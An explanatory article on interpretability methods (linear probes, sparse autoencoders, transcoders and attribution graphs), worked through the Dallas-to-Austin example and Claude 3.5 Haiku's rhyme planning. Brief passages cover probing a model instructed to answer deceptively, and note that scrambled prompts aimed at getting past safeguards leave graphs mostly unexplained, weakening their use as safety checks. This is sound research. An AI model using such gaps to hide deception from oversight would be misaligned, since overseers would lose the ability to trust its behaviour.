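# Attribution Graphs and Linear Probes: Tracing How Language Models Reach an Output and Detecting Concepts in Their Activations

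## Activations, features and the two questions asked of them

Attribution graphs and linear probes are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To turn input text into output text, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them, but they are hard to interpret because training determined what they represent and no programmer labeled them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict whether a concept, such as deception, is present. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output on one prompt.

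Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of the interest in this field comes from AI safety. External tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and a model's outputs can hide deception. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons to study a model's internals in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but warn that the resulting explanations are often incomplete.

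### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks of computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model continues with "Rome".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose for simplicity that each of the four words is one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on that token. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the model. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

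The stream then passes through the blocks, each of which contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each layer takes the stream as its input and adds its result back in:

stream after the block = stream before the block + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Attribution graphs depend on this addition, which lets a researcher ask how much of a later value came from a particular earlier component.

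Attention layers move information between positions. In the example, the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, the one over "in", and the embedding of "in" is the same in every sentence. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers could predict only from the current token, having learned, for instance, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Such a model would continue "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identically. For a model to tell them apart, attention has to carry information about the landmark to the final position. An attention layer does this with several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determines how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position.

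MLP layers process each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original size. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the stream. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero, so a neuron is either off or active to some degree. Barez and colleagues say that MLPs often recall facts, which makes them a plausible place for the step from the Colosseum to Rome, though it takes an experiment to find out whether the step happens there in a given model.

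After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If "Rome" has the highest logit, it is the model's most probable next token.

### From neurons to directions

Researchers have mostly found that individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than to a single concept such as the Colosseum or Italy. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image model, one neuron is active on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are common. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2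 percent, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of that failure may be due to GPT-4's limitations or to the requirement that explanations be short, and newer work has revived the argument for interpreting neurons directly.

A concept that is not represented by a single neuron may be represented by a pattern across many numbers. A list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions between the entries. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

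A residual stream with only three entries might have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "Italy". If the stream over "Colosseum" is (2, 1, 3), its dot product with that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0. If the stream over "Louvre" is (−1, 0.5, 3), the dot product is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. No single entry represents "Italy", and the third entry, though the largest in both vectors, doesn't affect either dot product. A direction that measures a concept in this way is called a concept direction.

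The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version is well supported, but evidence for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee that other concepts or models will fit the pattern. Results also depend heavily on how a researcher frames the concept. Lee and colleagues describe work on a small GPT model trained on games of Othello, in which linear probes for black against white stones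 reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" on the same kind of activations reached 99 percent.

Directions could also explain why neurons are polysemantic. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, and adding many more makes some of them overlap heavily. A space of thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with only a slight overlap between any two. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

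Overlap has a drawback, and a small example shows when it is worth accepting. Three concepts can fit into two dimensions if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87).

| Active concepts | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B, each at strength 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

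When only A is active, the false readings for B and C are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When A and B are both active, each reads at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports this trade-off in small networks trained to store five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more, despite the interference, when features were rarely active.

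This demonstrates superposition in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues argue with an example. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one kind, the model must guess among three tokens for the rest, and its average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron is active for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even though the model has no superposition.

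To find useful directions without knowing them beforehand, researchers train a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds the model's activations as a weighted sum of them. A training penalty keeps almost all the weights at zero on any one input. Each direction in the list is called a feature, and people name it by looking at the texts on which it is active.

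Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent that no feature describes. Attribution graphs have a similar gap, since their features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of an MLP layer.

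### Presence and cause

When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher can now ask two different questions. The first is whether the concept "Italy" is present in the activations over the last word, and the second is which internal steps produced "Rome".

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a concept is present in a model's activations. They have to choose the concept in advance and collect labelled examples, here sentences about landmarks in Italy and elsewhere, from which an algorithm fits the probe's weights. Applying the fitted probe to a new text takes only one dot product, so it can run over millions of texts. However, it measures only the concept the researchers chose to look for.

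An attribution graph traces the causes of an output, working backwards from the logit for "Rome" to the features and tokens that raised or lowered it, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand that "Italy" matters. It can also show unexpected features along the path. However, each graph covers a single prompt and includes only what the transcoder captured, and researchers still have to decide what each feature means.

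In a joint overview from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath call methods like probing supervised and methods like attribution graphs unsupervised. Supervised methods test a hypothesis the researcher already has, while unsupervised methods generate hypotheses to test. This distinction is separate from the one between presence and cause. A sparse autoencoder is unsupervised, but it lists which concepts are present and does not trace steps. Researchers also spent years studying steps with supervised methods, guessing at a mechanism and designing experiments to test the guess.

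### Changing the activations

A successful probe or a plausible graph is not enough to establish what the model does. Activations over "Colosseum" probably carry information about Italy, amphitheatres, tourism and ancient history, and a probe could detect any of these whether or not the answer "Rome" depends on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many different probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, so accuracy alone cannot identify which direction the model uses, if it uses any of them. A graph describes causes, but largely those in a substitute network, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat their graphs as hypotheses about the original model. In both cases, researchers can test the claim by changing the original model's activations and observing the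 effect on its output.

Ablation means removing something. In the three-number example, taking the "Italy" component out of the Colosseum vector turns (2, 1, 3) into (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with the direction is zero. If the model still answers "Rome", it did not need that component. Researchers also ablate whole neurons or layers by setting them to zero or to their average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

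Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation vector to see how the output changes. For example, adding twice the "Italy" direction to the Louvre vector raises its reading from −0.2 to 1.8. The test is whether the model then places the Louvre in Italy. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration of the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up the bridge feature made the model's replies centre on the bridge. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without intervention, particularly if the added vector is much larger than anything that occurs naturally.

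Activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts, is more controlled. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved numbers in place of the layer's own. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for each layer gives a rough map of where the model carries that information. The two prompts share their grammar and language, so the swap leaves those unchanged. To find where the model stores the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest swapping from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro". A swap detects only what differs between the prompts, so it would miss a component that prepares the model to name a city whatever the landmark.

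Experiments of this kind have confirmed that probes can detect information a model doesn't use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping activations did change the prediction, though probes found little information about the count there.

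Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They took an existing probe for truth, split the activations into sparse autoencoder features, and ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both flipped the answer on 13 percent of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27 percent. Ablating features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

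Some of this difference comes from the design, because the shared features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The difference also shrank, to 10.5 versus 5.9 percent, when the experimenters repeated the test with five random seeds. A more informative result is that removing the features that only the probe favoured shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed fewer answers.

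Interventions can also mislead, most often by making a component seem unimportant. If either of two components is enough to produce "Rome", disrupting one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring one at a time in an otherwise disrupted run would reveal both. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda insist that the two are different experiments. Disrupting a component in a working run tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it in a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Some models also contain backup attention heads that compensate when the usual ones fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so ablation showed only about 30 percent of the missing component's effect.

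## The capital of the state containing Dallas: how an attribution graph is built and tested

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps while computing a single token, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. It could also have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The output is the same either way, so Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt in March 2025 as the introductory example for their attribution graphs.

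A companion paper from the same team, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), develops the method on a small 18-layer research model and on Haiku. Much of the method builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which traced circuits by extending the strongest paths between features one step at a time and then merging the paths into a graph. *Circuit Tracing* added features that span several layers, nodes for the unexplained part of the computation, and a new way of cutting the graph down to a readable size.

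### Training the transcoder

A readable graph needs nodes that people can name, which rules out most neurons. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to name, but they describe only the activations at one point in the model. To trace how a feature at one layer affects a feature at a later one, a researcher would still have to account for the nonlinear neurons of the MLPs in between. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using sparsely active features in place of neurons.

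The graphs for Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features belongs to one layer, where it reads the residual stream, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The part that reads is called the encoder:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ. Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's encoder direction, so multiplying x(ℓ) by the matrix gives its dot product with every feature's direction. JumpReLU sets each dot product to zero if it is below the feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Most entries of a(ℓ) are therefore zero, and the rest are the positive activations of the features that passed their thresholds.

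The part that writes consists of decoders. The transcoder's estimate ŷ(ℓ) of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what all features at that layer and earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

As an invented example, suppose the stream has only three numbers, and a "Texas" feature at layer 5 has the encoder direction (0.5, 1, 0) and a threshold of 1. If the stream at the prompt's last word is (2, 4, 1), the dot product is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5, which is above the threshold, so the feature is active at strength 5. If its decoder is (0.2, 0, 0.4) for layer 5 and (0, 0.2, 0) for layer 6, the feature adds 5 times each decoder to the estimated MLP output at that layer, which is (1, 0, 2) at layer 5 and (0, 1, 0) at layer 6.

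Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs, added up over layers:

L_MSE = Σ over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The other is a sparsity penalty on active features:

L_sparsity = λ · Σ over layers and features of tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i )

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The term ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the feature's decoders. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

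The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. Training at this scale takes a lot of compute, partly because each feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 2-million-feature transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center chip. Training a 5-million-feature one for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

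### From a replacement model to a local one

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. Its attention layers work as usual. Each layer's input includes the errors of earlier layers, so small errors can compound.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model and the original model had the same most probable next token. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50 percent of the test prompts. Easy tokens would have raised the score, but the researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a replacement model that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining why the original made its prediction.

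For a single prompt, researchers can close the gap with a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and its normalization divisors, which are the numbers it divides the stream by to rescale it before each layer. Then they run the replacement model with the recorded attention patterns and divisors held fixed. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate.

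The result has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder that had learned nothing would match just as well, because the error terms would supply every MLP output. The graph's value as an explanation depends on how much of the MLP outputs the features account for, and on whether they produce them the way the original model does, a problem that comes up again with two-digit addition.

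### What an edge measures

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the most probable next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t gives the direct effect of s on t. If the source is a feature, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. To find w, one takes everything the source writes to the stream before the target's layer and measures how far it points along the target's encoder direction.

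In the invented example, a "say Austin" feature at layer 7 has the encoder direction (1, 1, 0.5). Below layer 7, the "Texas" feature writes (0.2, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.2, 0) per unit of activation, or (0.2, 0.2, 0.4) in total. The dot product of this total with the encoder direction is w = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, so the edge weight is 5 × 0.6 = 3. This calculation leaves out normalization and attention. In a real graph, w also includes every route by which attention heads carry the source feature's output to another position or back into the same one.

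This calculation works because the effects between features are linear. Doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution, regardless of the other features' activations. This would not be true in the original model, where a change in the stream would alter the attention patterns, the normalization and the MLP neurons, all of which respond nonlinearly. The local replacement model fixes the attention patterns and the normalization, so an attention head only multiplies its input by constants, and it replaces the neurons with the transcoder. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature, which acts only after the feature has added up its inputs.

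A feature's input before the threshold is therefore the sum of its incoming edges. For the "say Austin" feature, a sum of 5 might consist of 3 from "Texas" and 2 from other nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the last word but not why it moved. This omission matters a great deal for multiple-choice questions.

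A computer can find all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation that training uses. It repeats this for each target, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features.

### Influence, pruning and supernodes

An edge represents only the direct effect of one node on another, but a node can also affect the answer through other nodes. The small graph below, whose numbers are invented, shows how to add up these indirect effects. It has six nodes: the tokens "Dallas" and "capital", the features "Texas" and "say Austin", one error node, and the logit for "Austin".

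| Target | Incoming edges | As shares of the total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 from "Dallas", 1 from the error node | 0.8, 0.2 |
| "say Austin" | 3 from "Texas", 1.5 from "capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Logit for "Austin" | 4 from "say Austin", 0.5 from "Texas", 0.5 from the error node | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

The last column gives each edge as a share of the sum of all edges into the same target. Real graphs also have negative edges, where one node suppresses another. Ameisen and colleagues drop the minus signs before dividing, so the shares measure the strength of an effect but not its direction.

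The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the logit is the sum over all paths between them. "Texas" has a direct path worth 0.1 and a path through "say Austin" worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its influence is 0.58. "Dallas" has three paths:

- through "Texas" and "say Austin": 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384
- through "Texas" alone: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- through "say Austin" alone: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

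Its influence is about 0.54, of which only 0.08 bypasses "Texas". The other influences are 0.80 for "say Austin", 0.24 for "capital" and about 0.22 for the error node.

Listing paths by hand is impossible in a graph with thousands of nodes, but matrix algebra gives the same result. Let A now stand for the table of shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The matrix A contains the paths of one step, A² the sums over all paths of two steps, A³ of three, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them up:

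B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model, which limits the length of any path. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, a node's score is its average influence on their logits, weighted by each token's probability.

Pruning keeps the nodes that rank highest on this score until they account for a set share of the total, by default about 80 percent. A similar rule then removes weak edges. In the invented graph, "say Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" hold 81 percent of the total influence. Cutting there would leave a clear path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but it would also remove "capital", the node that leads the model to name a capital. A pruned graph can therefore look simpler than the computation it summarizes.

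In real graphs, the default pruning settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. Completeness in the table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors. Pruned nodes count as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
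|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, and many of those nodes do nearly the same thing. Researchers therefore label the features and merge related ones by hand into supernodes. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph activates on text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect is irrelevant to this prompt, so the feature can count as a "Texas" feature. On another prompt, it might belong in a different group.

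Grouping features into supernodes depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention, to limit the risk of fitting the groups to the results.

### The Dallas graph and its tests

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" and also raise the logit for "Austin" directly.

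The graph also contains a shortcut, with some edges running straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both this shortcut and real two-step reasoning. More surprisingly, they also found a late feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" in contexts where it is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

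The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". The two branches are therefore largely separate until they meet at "say Austin", as in the graph.

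The outputs changed in matching ways. Inhibiting "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, because it still had the instruction to name a capital but no longer had information about the state. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it produce words that were not capitals.

In a stronger test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" ones. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin should not have answered with California's capital, since the prompt still said "Dallas". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes only with larger activations,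 perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

The experimental method makes inhibition results harder to interpret. Both papers use constrained patching, in which the experimenter computes altered MLP outputs for all layers up to a chosen one, holds them fixed, and lets the rest of the model run. Attention patterns also stay fixed. Up to the chosen layer, a feature's direct effects have to agree with the graph, because the experiment uses the same encoder and decoder vectors that determine the edge weights. If inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas" within that range, the result is therefore partly guaranteed. The informative effects are those further along the path, especially those on the model's output, so the output "Sacramento" is better evidence than any of the changes in feature activations.

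The strength of the interventions is another reason for caution. In the invented graph, setting "Texas" to zero leaves "say Austin" with an input of 2, still above its threshold of 1. Reversing the sign of "Texas" lowers the input to −1 and switches "say Austin" off. In real models too, experimenters often have to multiply a feature's value by a negative number to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest in place. They also typically try an intervention at several layers and report the one with the largest effect. The tests therefore show that the "Texas" features can control which capital the model names, but they do not measure how much of the original answer came from the two-step route rather than the shortcut.

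Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google whose graph also contained a "Texas" group. They multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30 percent. The swap thus works in a second model from a different company, though again with activations far outside the normal range.

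### How much a graph captures

The transcoder's reconstruction error gives a rough idea of how much the features miss. It was about 11.5 percent for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for the largest on Haiku. These figures are averages over all layers and tokens, but a reader of a graph needs to know how much of one particular answer the features explain. Two scores measure this, and the invented graph can illustrate both.

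The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that starts from tokens rather than error nodes. In the invented graph, the tokens have a combined influence of 0.784 and the error node has 0.216, so the score is 0.78. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the logit. Here that share is 0.9 for the logit, 1 for "say Austin" and 0.8 for "Texas", and the weighted average is 0.91.

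Completeness is higher because it includes partial credit for paths that are mostly explained, such as one with a single error halfway along. The replacement score counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues compare two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features, on a representative prompt for the 18-layer model. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer.

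| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer graphs explain almost the same share of each step, but researchers can trace much more from end to end in the cross-layer graph, probably because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, which asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, paths from token to logit averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If features explain about 80 percent of each step, they explain 64 percent of a two-step path, while at 78 percent per step they explain only 37 percent of a four-step path.

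The per-layer paths were longer because the same concept reappeared at layer after layer. One path consisted of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the merging can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this.

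Influence scores are useful predictors of what happens in the original model. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

These scores don't measure whether a person will understand the graph. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they gained satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of these successes, which they selected because the method worked. On such prompts, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

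In one of the failures, a prompt written in scrambled letters and erratic capitals asked for an office macro that steals passwords. Haiku refused. The graph for this refusal contained refusal-related features at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph could not show how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

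Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by this, because the scrambled text is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. It is still a serious limitation for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose, and transcoders are least reliable on such prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

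The problem extends beyond scrambled text. In a joint overview from several laboratories that reproduced the method, Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. A software bug also inflated the error nodes in some graphs for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Decode Research's *Releases* page says the bug affected one type of transcoder and was fixed in January 2026.

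### Open tools and the models they cover

Only Anthropic can build these graphs for Haiku, because that requires the model's weights. For open models, the software has been public since May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced Circuit Tracer, a library that builds and prunes graphs and runs interventions. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellowship program. The research group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can enter a prompt, explore the graph and group its nodes. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint overview.

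Circuit Tracer works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. At launch it covered two models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the following for version 0.5.0.

| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
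| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

The same version, from April 2026, added support for transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained for Llama-3 8B Instruct. Since February 2026, users have also been able to start a graph from any direction in activation space, including a probe's, instead of a logit.

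To run the library on Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, which free online services can provide. They recommend up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Researchers have also trained their own transcoders for models beyond those listed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images as well as text.

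Training is the harder part, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer an open library for it in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2 1B, with about a million features in total, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Much of the engineering concerns storage. The activations for 300 million training tokens would take up about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to around 4. Their graphs reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both are higher than the 18-layer model's scores, but the models and prompts differ, so this does not show that the newer transcoders are better.

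Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a new version of the Dallas graph with nodes for attention as well as for MLP features, based on work by the group OpenMOSS. Neuronpedia offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than most of those in the table.

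Model size remains the main restriction on open research. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that circuits for multi-step recall in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, which gives some reason to expect findings from small models to carry over. But small models don't show many of the behaviors that researchers most want to explain, such as giving reasons that differ from the ones that produced the answer. Open circuit studies of models above 8 billion parameters are still rare, and the lack of transcoders for large models limits this work.

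## Rhyming couplets: finding a planned word before it is written

Writing a line of rhyming verse is harder than completing the Dallas prompt with a single token, because the last word has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead to it sensibly. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by giving it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and instructing it to complete the couplet. Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it picks its most probable token at each step.

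Haiku could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" and only then choosing a word that rhymes and makes sense, such as "rabbit". Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" before it starts the line and picking the other words to fit. The researchers expected improvisation because language models learn to predict one token at a time.

### Features for "rabbit" before the second line

Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" leads to the newline token between the two lines. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with it. These in turn activate features on the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme.

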